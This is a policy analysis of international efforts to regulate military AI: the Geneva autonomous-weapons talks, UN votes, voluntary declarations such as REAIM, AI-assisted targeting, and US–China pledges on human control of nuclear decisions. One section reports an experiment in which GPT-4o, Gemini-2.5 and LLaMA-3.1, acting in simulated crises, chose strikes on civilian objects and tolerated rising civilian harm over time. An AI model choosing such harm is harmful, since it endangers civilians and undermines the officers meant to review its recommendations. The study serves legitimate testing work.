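Governments that expect to be outvoted elsewhere have good reason to like the consensus rule, and it helps keep them in the talks. India told the preparatory committee that the CCW was the right forum because it brings major military powers together with a wider membership. The parties banned blinding laser weapons under this rule, but on autonomous weapons it has mostly produced delay. In 2021 the expert group failed to adopt a substantive report, which left that year's Review Conference with little to build on. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, attributes much of this failure to opposition from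 Russia and a few other states, particularly India and Cuba.

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, decides by majority vote. It adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons with 161 votes in favour in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in 2026. The 2025 resolution asked CCW parties to work towards completing the experts' elements "with a view to future negotiation". Five states voted against it and eight abstained, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), which called the resolution modest. The 2026 resolution went further by calling for negotiations, and it still received seven more votes in favour than in 2025.

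The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against the 2026 resolution, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The United States, Russia and Israel object that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, citing Reuters. North Korea had boasted of a new AI-enabled torpedo system shortly before the Geneva conference.

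These votes show what most governments want, but they do not require any state to negotiate. Many of the 163 states have no advanced autonomous weapons, so they would give up little under a treaty. Russia was one of five states that voted against in New York, but in Geneva it could block a decision on its own.

The convention offers a way to start treaty talks without consensus. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that under Article 8 a state can propose a new protocol in writing. The UN Secretary-General then asks all parties for their views, and if a majority agrees, a negotiating conference open to every state follows. A majority is 65 parties, and by August 2026, 66 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, though some of them may have meant negotiations that included the United States and Russia. The majority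 also decides only whether the conference meets, not what it can adopt. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 in September.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama put forward the most ambitious plan in October. They wanted to negotiate a protocol that would ban specific categories of autonomous weapon, restrict the development and use of others, and keep people responsible for the use of force, according to Al Bayan. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on these weapons, circulated a slower version. Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, a fund that supports a treaty, compares the two timetables in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. At the conference, the United States instead proposed a five-year process on optional guidelines.

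| Plan | Time allowed | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | 25 days of negotiations | Draft protocol in 2027 |
| Peru | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | Draft protocol by 2028 |
| United States | Five years | Non-binding guidelines |
| Adopted mandate | 2027 and 2028 | An instrument whose legal nature remains open |

The conference stalled before it could discuss any of these plans. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda over the role of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups. It wanted them to speak only at the end of the session, and no other state backed this demand, according to a report by the German news agency DPA cited in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

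Russia had laid the groundwork for this objection in September, when it told the preparatory committee that the rules of procedure gave observers no automatic right to speak in plenary meetings and complained of politicised accusations against states, according to the United Nations transcript of the opening meeting. It let observers speak that week on condition that this set no precedent. Campaigners suspect that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. That may be so, but the dispute over observers dates back to at least 2023, and Russia has also raised it at CCW meetings on other weapons.

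The dispute pushed most of the week's talks into closed informal sessions. On Thursday Russia repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, which appeared before the final compromise. On Friday evening the delegates had to move to a smaller room upstairs because technicians were preparing the main hall for the opening ceremony of the world chess championship. HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, which carries a report by the news agency AFP, describes delegates huddling around the Russian representative during a break and 15 of them later conferring on a staircase.

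A draft that AFP saw that night would have launched negotiations on a "framework protocol". This protocol would essentially have codified the humanitarian law that already applies to autonomous weapons and explored ways to implement it, with further rules "where appropriate". Treaty supporters had therefore already given up a lot. Even keeping the word "negotiate" in the mandate would not have guaranteed either of the bans the ICRC wanted.

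The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and that the conference had settled on "elaborate" instead (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). He announced the compromise at about 4:30 on Saturday morning.

Accounts differ on how isolated Russia was. An anonymous diplomat told AFP during the night that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "nobody's innocent" and hinted that other countries stood behind Russia. According to the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine, diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians had stalled in bad faith while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept. These accounts are compatible if Russia did most of the blocking and other governments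 were content with the result. The United States had, after all, opened the week by proposing non-binding guidelines.

### What the new mandate changes

Under the new mandate, a group of governmental experts will develop an instrument over two years and recommend what legal form it should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews. The group must work by consensus. The Swiss foreign ministry, which credits Peru with helping to broker the compromise, said states would decide the legal form once they had finished the text.

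The parties had already used the word "elaborate" in 2021, when they told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked it to formulate a set of elements of an instrument. In 2026 they asked for the instrument itself, which is a real step because the group can no longer complete its task by listing topics on which states agree.

The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty either. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted that convention five years later. But that committee knew it was writing a convention, whereas the autonomous weapons group could meet its mandate with a political declaration.

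Deciding the legal form last may make drafting easier, since a government can discuss a limit on target types without first agreeing to be bound by it. It may also weaken the text. A state that wants a treaty could accept vaguer rules in the hope of making them binding, then find in 2028 that Russia or the United States will accept them only as guidelines.

A binding protocol would apply only to the states that choose to join it, not to every party to the convention. The United States and Russia could let other states conclude one without joining it themselves. They still have reasons to resist, since a treaty can put pressure on states that never join. India's request that states avoid "stigmatization" of new technologies reflects a similar concern.

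### Where governments stand

Press reports conflict on the positions of several countries. RBC-Ukraine, again relaying the Guardian, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye as opponents of a binding agreement. IBTimes UK, relaying the American broadcaster NPR, puts France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. The United Nations transcript of the preparatory committee's September meeting records what governments themselves requested and is a better guide, although some positions may have shifted by November.

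| State | What it asked for in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Austria, Brazil, Ireland, New Zealand | A mandate to negotiate, leading to a binding protocol or other binding instrument |
| Mexico, South Africa | A clear negotiating mandate |
| Norway, Switzerland | Negotiations towards binding rules, possibly combined with guidelines or political commitments |
| France | A new mandate, which could be a negotiating one, but flexibility to reach consensus |
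| Germany | Further work on a "meaningful instrument", legal form unstated |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate with broad support that builds on the September text |
| Japan | Work towards rules that can command consensus |
| South Korea | Continued talks in the CCW that include all major states |
| Singapore | An open mind, possibly more detailed legal, operational and technical work |
| India | Time for the group to continue deliberating |
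| China | A mutually acceptable mandate, reached by consensus |
| Israel | Continued discussion, with the outcome not prejudged |
| United States | A multi-year mandate to clarify how existing law applies, with voluntary exchanges on national practice |
| Russia | A new mandate for a forum for discussion, with no additional restrictions |

France does not fit either press account well. It was willing to negotiate, and in November it promoted a hybrid that would combine binding and non-binding provisions. Germany had signed a joint working paper with France, Italy, Spain, Pakistan and 39 others, listed by the United Nations (2025), whose signatories were ready to negotiate. Readiness to negotiate an instrument is weaker than support for a binding one, which may explain why one newspaper counted France and Germany as opponents and a broadcaster counted them as supporters. Britain, Japan and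 South Korea asked for neither a treaty nor a ban on discussing one. Of the six supposed opponents, only Türkiye had clearly said, when it joined the September consensus, that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty.

China's position is harder to establish. The Guardian places China and Iran among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, but both had abstained in the First Committee three weeks earlier. In September China said only that it supported the continued development of rules for emerging technologies and wanted a mandate acceptable to all. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations describes the Chinese position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China can remain ambiguous because nobody forces it to choose while Russia is blocking.

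Counts of the treaty's supporters vary for a similar reason. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that have at some point supported a binding instrument, whether or not they belong to the CCW. Reuters counted about 100 that supported negotiating binding rules in November. Both counts are a majority, but most of the countries that lead in developing these weapons are outside that majority or uncommitted.

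Singapore said that many people see a binding instrument as the gold standard, but that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed out. The Philippines said that the great powers should not treat the issue as mainly theirs. Both points have some merit, because a treaty would not restrain most of the weapons if the main producers stayed out, and might not restrain them much if those producers had to approve every line.

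### Whether existing law is enough

Nobody in Geneva disputes that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other. The United States and Russia argue that a new rule would therefore either repeat the law or forbid something the law permits, and Russia sees no convincing reason for further prohibitions. Russia also argued that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a subjective term that states could interpret differently, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. In the week of the Geneva conference, the United States reported that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, but it still did not support a treaty.

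Austria replies that general rules already lead to "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Türkiye and Austria, for example, have read the September text on control in conflicting ways. The ICRC adds that shared rules would give developers clarity and spare them costly redesigns. The United States acknowledged part of the problem in September, when it listed how existing law applies to these weapons among the subjects on which the group needed more time. A government can believe that the law is sufficient and still needs explaining, but commanders need the explanation before they use the weapons, and the United States proposed to spend five years on it.

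The claim that new rules would be redundant is strongest against a protocol that only codifies existing law, which is roughly what the draft from the last night described. The claim does not apply to the ICRC's proposal to ban weapons that target people, because that ban is meant to go beyond existing law. Governments can reject the ban as too restrictive, but they would then be making a military judgement about which weapons to keep. Existing law gives them a great deal of freedom to make that judgement, and they would understandably defend it.

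### Two readings of the result

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while granting that it could be seen positively or negatively. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and Nakamitsu stressed that the path to one was "still open". The Swiss foreign ministry called the decision a significant step forward, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026). Switzerland saw progress in that the major military powers had agreed to help write a common text after more than ten years of discussion.

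Campaigners saw the decision as another postponement. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, accused states of "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out that states can agree on treaties in 15 months. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and urged states to answer the First Committee's call for negotiations.

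How much the delay matters depends partly on how quickly these weapons spread. Experts told DPA that there was no evidence yet that fully autonomous lethal weapons were in use, while Stop Killer Robots says armed forces have already tested or deployed autonomous weapons, including in Ukraine. Part of this disagreement is about definitions, since the Harpy, which has long been in service, fits the September characterisation. Some of the evidence for urgency concerns other weapons. Alabama Public Radio cites a UN figure that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, but people controlled those drones remotely, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might not have covered them.

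The stronger argument against waiting is that a weapon becomes harder to restrict as armies rely on it more. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, also warns that autonomous weapons are far easier to buy or build than nuclear ones, including for criminal groups. A treaty could not bind such groups directly, but it could restrict manufacture and transfer by states and the companies they regulate. The experts' text contained a paragraph on such restrictions until 3 September, and the new group could restore it if no party objects.

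## Voluntary declarations on military AI

The Geneva talks, which will now run until 2028, deal only with autonomous weapons. They leave out software that recommends targets for an officer to approve, and military AI for planning, intelligence and cyber operations. Since 2023 governments have tried to set a minimum for all of these uses through non-binding declarations. These need no ratification, and no single state can block one, because states that object can stay out. A declaration can work as a minimum only if someone can tell when a state has fallen below it.

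### The Political Declaration, measure by measure

The United States led the first of these efforts, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed it (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*). It applies to all "military AI capabilities", including programs that only produce recommendations and never control a weapon.

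Each of the declaration's ten measures begins with "States should" or an equivalent. In a list at the end, the endorsing states commit to implementing them.

| Measure | What states should do | What would clearly break it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Have their armed forces adopt and implement the principles | Never adopting them |
| B | Take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews, to keep use lawful | Taking no steps at all |
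| C | Have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications | Fielding targeting software without any senior oversight |
| D | Take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias | Very little, since almost any step would count |
| E | Ensure that personnel exercise appropriate care | Very little, since nothing defines "appropriate" |
| F | Make methods, data, design and documentation open to audit by their own defence staff | Buying a model whose maker hides its data from the army's auditors |
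| G | Train the people who use AI or approve its use, including against automation bias | Letting an untrained officer approve targets |
| H | Give each capability explicit, well-defined uses and engineer it for them | Choosing targets with a program built for logistics |
| I | Test rigorously within those uses throughout the life cycle, and monitor systems that keep learning | Installing an update without testing it |
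| J | Build in safeguards against failure, such as a way to deactivate the system | Fielding a system with no safeguard at all |

Measures F to I are specific enough that breaches can be identified. Suppose the commander from the first section has software that marks trucks as probable ammunition carriers. If the lieutenant who approves the marks has never learned that the software performs badly in rain, the army has broken measure G. If the manufacturer sends a new version and the army uses it without testing it, the army has broken measure I.

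Outsiders would probably never hear of either breach. The declaration provides only for the army's own auditors, and no outside body receives reports. Endorsing states promise to "release appropriate information" about how they implement the measures, but each state decides what is appropriate.

Measure H is awkward to apply to the AI models that armed forces now buy. Drinkall lists contracts for Defense LLaMA, a version of a Meta model that Scale AI tuned for military planning, and for Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose model hosted on a secure cloud for classified work. An army can state fairly precisely what Defense LLaMA is for. Claude can summarise an intercepted message, draft a supply order or compare two plans of attack, but nobody engineered it specifically for any of these tasks. An army could still satisfy the measure by approving a general-purpose model for a short list of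 tasks and testing it on each one.

None of the declaration's ten measures forbids a particular use of AI. A state could follow all of them and still let software recommend any kind of target, at any speed, subject only to existing IHL. The declaration therefore sets a minimum only for how carefully an army prepares.

The declaration's standing has become uncertain because its sponsor, the United States, has changed course. In late 2025 the US *Explanation of vote* on a UN resolution called the country the "gold standard" for using AI, citing its policy on autonomous weapons and its military's ethical principles but not the declaration. The statement also welcomed work with other nations outside the UN, which would leave room for the declaration. But the United States did not endorse a text of that kind when other governments offered one in February 2026.

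### The summits in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

That text came from the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea began. Companies, universities and campaigners attend these summits alongside governments.

At the first summit, in The Hague, REAIM (2023) issued a Call to Action. Most of its 25 paragraphs recognise, note or invite something. One states that adopting AI too slowly may bring a military disadvantage and adopting it too early may cause inadvertent harm, which is true but gives a defence ministry little guidance. The firmest promise is to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions made with AI. Another paragraph calls for human oversight that takes account of people's limited time and capacity, a point that later became important in the debate about targeting software.

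The Seoul summit produced a Blueprint for Action, published as REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024). It listed five applications that deserve particular attention: decision-support systems for combat, AI-enabled weapons, and AI in cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. It also encouraged effective legal reviews and called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, considered these two points and the paragraph on data governance the most important for developing norms. The Blueprint stressed that responsible use must not hamper research and innovation, which probably made it easier for governments with ambitious military programmes to accept.

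The A Coruña text, called Pathways to Action, is the most practical of the three. In it, REAIM invites states to do the following, among other things:

- conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, means and methods of warfare;
- put operators through a structured familiarisation phase before they use a system in operations;
- link each system to the uses for which they have tested it;
- keep audit trails and a mechanism for reporting incidents;
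- appoint a national official for responsible military AI.

An outsider could check the last of these commitments with a phone call. Other commitments are weaker. For example, states need only "consider" risk assessments before deployment, and the text calls only for legal reviews "consistent with applicable international legal obligations", so it does not oblige a state to conduct reviews unless that state already has a duty to do so.

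The text emphasises that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". How much human involvement is appropriate depends on the operational context, the task, the technology, and human factors such as training and fatigue. This is the most direct statement on targeting software in any of these declarations, but it gives states a great deal of discretion.

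Support fell as the texts became more concrete. More than 50 states endorsed the Call to Action, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). At the close of the Seoul summit, 61 supported the Blueprint, according to the South Korean Foreign Ministry. On the day the A Coruña summit ended, 35 of the 85 countries attending supported its declaration, according to a Reuters report carried by the newspaper Dawn. These closing-day figures are the fairest comparison because governments kept joining the A Coruña declaration afterwards. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45.

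China and the United States both endorsed the Call to Action, but only the United States endorsed the Blueprint, and neither endorsed the Pathways in Spain. Russia, India and Israel did not endorse the Pathways either. Britain, France and Pakistan did, so the text has some support among nuclear-armed states. Ukraine also endorsed it, and has more recent experience of drone warfare than almost any other endorser. Dawn's report that China was also outside the earlier "blueprint for action" is accurate for Seoul and probably does not contradict RSIS's account of The Hague.

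Factors besides the text's greater demands may help explain why states left. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) cites several delegates who said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions fears that the United States might annex Greenland, and a loss of momentum after the summit slipped from 2025 to 2026. An expert commission set up by the first summit had proposed more demanding ideas, including a permanent forum for dialogue, but the Pathways left them out. The summit closed with no indication of whether there would be a fourth.

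### The General Assembly's talks

The Netherlands and South Korea took the same subject to the UN General Assembly, where every state has a vote. A resolution they sponsored in 2024 asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. Only 31 member states replied, compared with 73 that had answered a similar request about autonomous weapons that year. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, take this as a sign that states are better prepared to discuss autonomous weapons. Many governments may not have decided yet what they think about other military uses of AI.

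The Secretary-General's report of June 2025 drew on those replies. Many contributors thought the risks were greatest when AI supports decisions to use force. The report lists AI that directly supports combat among 11 priorities for further talks and recommends a dedicated process open to all states. It also records the view that initiatives outside the UN, such as the Political Declaration and REAIM, risk fragmenting the subject and undermining more inclusive efforts.

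In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a second resolution, with 167 states in favour and 5 against, according to the United Nations. The opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. China neither opposed it nor abstained. The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. This time it announced that it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and called an attempt to settle AI's future at the UN a gross violation of national sovereignty. In practice, the resolution mainly arranged a three-day meeting, so the United States was objecting to what such meetings might lead to.

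That meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes it as the first UN gathering of its kind. The proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed anything binding. Participants largely agreed only on the need for further consultations. The South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states use the following months to prepare options for the Assembly's autumn session. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from the Geneva security policy centre GCSP, describes the talks as a possible start for a permanent forum that could bring the scattered initiatives together, but predicts that the great powers' reluctance will make this difficult.

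Two years of work in the General Assembly have therefore produced a forum where states can discuss a standard of conduct for military AI, but no standard itself. Far more states are present than at any REAIM summit, but the country whose forces have made some of the best-documented use of AI in targeting is not.

### AI-assisted targeting as a test

Klare reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran during the American and Israeli air strikes of February to April 2026. According to Drinkall, Palantir supplies Maven, which combines data from many sensors to detect threats and help coordinate attacks. In Gaza, according to press reports, Israeli analysts and officers checked targets proposed by Lavender and Gospel, the programs described in the first section.

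The main dispute is about how much officers achieve by checking the targets that software proposes. Using software does not make a strike unlawful. Strikes planned by analysts with paper maps have also hit the wrong building, and a program that detects a family on the roof may save their lives. But the more targets software proposes in a day, the more an army needs to know about what happens between the proposal and the strike. This includes how long each officer looked at a proposal, how many proposals officers rejected, and how many of those they approved turned out to be wrong. An army that recorded this information could show whether its officers were exercising judgement.

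An officer's approval can be a weak safeguard because of automation bias, or too much trust in the software. Suppose the software examines 1,000 trucks in a district, of which 20 carry ammunition and the rest belong to farmers. If it marks 95% of the ammunition trucks and 5% of the farmers' trucks, it will mark 19 ammunition trucks and 49 farmers' trucks, so 72% of its marks will be wrong. An officer who has heard that the software is 95% accurate might expect only three or four mistakes among the 68.

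A careful officer could still catch most of the 49, but may have nothing to check against except the satellite image and phone signals that misled the software. The officer also has little time, because the software can mark the next truck faster than a person can examine the last one. And approving a target that the system recommended may be easier to explain than rejecting one that later turned out to be real. After some weeks, the officer's approval may add very little to the software's output. Many participants in the Geneva talks also warned that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgement.

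The declarations recognise the problem but offer mild remedies. The Political Declaration relies on training, which would help the officer understand why so many marks are wrong but would not provide a second source of information or more time. Under the Seoul Blueprint, personnel should be able to "understand, explain, trace and trust" the outputs of military AI, although the danger here is too much trust. In A Coruña, REAIM invited industry to address user interface design, which could do more good than training. For instance, a program might show the officer the raw image and reveal its own assessment only after the officer has recorded one.

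Probably none of these texts would have required the United States to fight differently in Iran. Of the texts it had endorsed, the Political Declaration is the most specific. The United States would have broken its promise if untrained American officers had approved Maven's suggestions, or if the military had never tested the program for that kind of war. But with training and testing, it could have used Maven on as many targets, and as quickly, as it did. No measure in the declaration sets a minimum time for reviewing a target or requires officers to confirm it from an independent source. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target comes from IHL, which applied anyway.

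The Pathways would have added a requirement for audit trails, which could record when the software proposed a target, what evidence the officer opened and when the officer approved it. Investigators could then distinguish an officer who spent ten minutes comparing images from one who approved forty targets in the same time. But the text does not oblige a state to show the records to anyone outside its government, and neither the United States nor Israel has endorsed it.

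Applying the same test to Israel's conduct in Gaza gives a similar result. Even full compliance with all the declarations would have left open the questions that matter most to people living near a target, such as how certain an analyst must be that a name on Lavender's list belongs to a fighter. Existing law addresses that question only in general terms.

### Language models in simulated wars

The declarations agree most on the need for better testing, and Drinkall's experiment shows what a test of a targeting model could measure. He placed three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, in 90 simulated crises across three regions. Each crisis ran for several turns. In each turn, the models acted as agents for the countries involved and chose military actions, and the consequences shaped the next turn.

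Two of the four measures concern the legal rules on targets. The Civilian Target Rate tracks attacks on civilian objects, which the law forbids. The Dual-use Target Rate tracks attacks on objects with both civilian and military functions, such as a bridge that carries commuters and tanks. These attacks are sometimes lawful, so a high rate is a sign of risk more than proof of a violation. The other two measures are the average and maximum, over a simulation, of a simulated "non-combatant casualty value", which Drinkall adapted from military doctrine to express how much civilian harm a model will tolerate.

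LLaMA-3.1 chose almost four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini-2.5. Its choices also allowed more harm, with an average casualty value of 28.4 against 17.6. Rates of breaching the rule of distinction ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%.

The change over time may matter more for an officer supervising such a system. Across the simulations, the average casualty value rose by about two-thirds, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. An officer who found the first recommendations sensible might have stopped examining them closely by the time they became more dangerous. A short acceptance test would not reveal this rise either, so an army that wants to satisfy measure I of the Political Declaration should test its models in long crises. Part of the rise may reflect the simulated wars getting worse, and human commanders might also have accepted more harm as that happened. A comparison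 group of officers playing the same crises would have helped to show how much of the rise was due to the models themselves.

Drinkall used the models as their makers released them, so he does not claim to predict how the military's own systems behave. An army could tune a model on its own rules of engagement, block it from selecting hospitals as targets, or have a lawyer review each plan. He also does not assume that each crisis has one correct response. His method has remained more useful than his numbers, because a defence ministry could run the same crises on any model it is thinking of buying and publish the results without revealing how it plans to use the model.

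None of the declarations requires such a benchmark or sets a minimum score. A government could therefore buy the worst-performing of the three models and still describe its testing as rigorous.

### Limits set by suppliers

Companies can also set a minimum by refusing to supply their models for certain military uses. Drinkall notes that OpenAI, Google and Meta have removed bans on military and warfare-related use from their policies. In June 2025 OpenAI won a US defence contract to develop AI agents for uses including warfighting and intelligence, and a month later Anthropic, Google and xAI won contracts that covered planning and targeting.

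In 2026 Anthropic and the US defence department openly disputed limits the company had set on military use, which the department rejected. A supplier can write such limits into a contract and may be able to withhold the product if the customer breaks them. A government that endorses the Political Declaration faces no comparable consequence for breaking it.

A company's limit on military use covers only its own products. If one of four competing suppliers refuses a task, the customer can ask the other three, and the company that refuses loses the business. One can also reasonably object to letting a company decide how an elected government fights, because its managers answer to its owners, not to voters, and might withdraw a system during a war while soldiers depend on it. The company could reply that no one has to sell a product for every lawful purpose. A common rule agreed by governments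 would largely avoid both problems, because it would apply to every supplier and have public authority.

### Building practice or replacing law

REAIM's defenders argue that voluntary texts make stronger rules easier to agree on later. The Pathways describe the summits as a place to "incubate and nurture ideas". If thirty armies write audit trails into their purchasing contracts, their governments will find it easier to accept a treaty requiring audit trails, since they will already have paid for them. The texts have become more practical, moving from general concerns at The Hague to familiarisation phases and incident reports at A Coruña. They also address decision-support systems, which the autonomous weapons talks leave out.

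There is much less evidence that the texts have changed what armies do. RSIS reasonably treats the number of endorsements as an indicator of governments' willingness to accept limits, but a signature does not show that anyone has trained an operator or tested a model. RSIS itself argues that a future summit should move away from outcome documents and work on ways to implement them. Such texts also will not easily become customary law, because they are deliberately written to avoid creating any sense of legal obligation.

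Critics fear that governments will offer voluntary texts in place of binding ones. The fear has some basis in the case of autonomous weapons, since the United States brought a proposal for non-binding guidelines to the November conference. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained to the Los Angeles Times afterwards that states had agreed it was sufficient "to just talk about the issue".

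The list of A Coruña endorsers offers some evidence against a general version of the charge. It includes Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama, which were among the seven states that proposed treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons in October 2026. Endorsing a voluntary text evidently did not satisfy them. The United States declined both the voluntary text and the treaty, so it cannot have used the Pathways as an excuse. There is also no treaty on decision-support systems under negotiation that a declaration could displace, and a binding ban on AI in targeting was only one of several ideas at the Geneva talks in June.

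If any provision of these texts is to become binding, the one on audit trails is a good candidate. Audit trails would not stop a commander from attacking a lawful target, and armies have their own reasons to want a record of what went wrong. But the same record could later be used as evidence against the officer who approved the strike, or the government that ordered it. A state might keep such records willingly for its own use but refuse to show them to anyone else.

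## United States–China understandings on human control of force

Neither China nor the United States joined the A Coruña declaration on military AI, but their presidents have made promises to each other about keeping the use of force under human control. The first, in 2024, covered nuclear weapons, where an error in military software could cause a catastrophe. In November 2026 the American side announced a second, much broader promise about military decisions in general. Two governments can agree on wording faster than the 128 parties in Geneva, and a minimum that these two respected would cover much of the world's most advanced military AI. However, the public knows of the second promise only from a television interview.

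### Where AI could enter a nuclear decision

Before a nuclear launch, satellites and radars pick something up, analysts judge whether it is an attack, advisers brief the leader on the options, and the leader decides. Crews then carry out the order. Software can do part of the work at every step. AI's main job in these systems is to detect threats, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), which draws on talks among experts from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. AI can separate faint signals from noise, combine data from many sensors, recommend responses, and show the likely consequences of each response.

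In September 1983, a Soviet officer caught one of the most dangerous false alarms of a nuclear attack. A satellite system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches and reported five American missiles in flight. The officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because he thought a real attack would begin with far more than five. Better detection should reduce false alarms, and a modern program might not make that mistake. But it might merge the satellite data with radar and intercepted messages into a single estimate, such as a 94% chance of attack, and an officer could then no longer see that the figure depended mostly on sunlight reflected from clouds. Its developers also could not have tested it on data from a real nuclear war, because nobody has fought one since 1945.

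AI could also change how long people have to think. If software cuts an analysis from eight minutes to one, the leader gains seven minutes, unless the armed forces use that time to launch sooner. The Future of Life Institute points out that if both sides use AI for speed, neither gains an advantage, and both may have to leave more of the work to machines.

AI can add to the risk of nuclear war even if it has no role in launch decisions. China relies on mobile land-based nuclear missiles, which are safe only while the United States does not know where all of them are. If AI made it possible to track them, China might fear losing them in a first strike and use them earlier in a crisis. A rule requiring human control would not prevent this, because people could make every decision in that sequence.

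### What the nuclear promises cover

In a 2022 working paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. The promise therefore covers the warnings and briefings that inform a decision, as well as the actions of the crews who carry it out.

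REAIM's 2024 Seoul Blueprint used nearly the same words. All three countries endorsed it, but Russia and China did not. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The United States objected generally to UN control over AI that year, so its vote does not necessarily mean that it has given up its own promise.

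China and the United States first reached an understanding on human control of force in Lima in November 2024, where, according to the White House, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An official Chinese summary echoed this, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, which carries a Reuters report. The United States conceded little, since a month earlier the Biden administration had already prohibited the use of AI to get around its launch procedures, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes. It was a bigger step for China, which had resisted making such a declaration in public.

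The Lima wording covers less than the 2022 promise because it applies only to the decision itself. Suppose software produces the warning, writes the briefing and ranks one of three prepared responses first. A president who then has six minutes to choose still literally controls the decision, but may know nothing about the attack except what the software reported. The Future of Life Institute raises this problem and suggests stricter rules, under which states would use AI only to support decisions, compare its warnings with another source, and keep the launch command physically disconnected from the warning and decision-support systems. These rules would be a better minimum, but compliance would be very hard to check because inspectors cannot see algorithms as they can missiles.

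The Lima statement also had no institution to develop it. The two governments held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the second round never took place after Trump returned to office, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The first round had gone badly. According to Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

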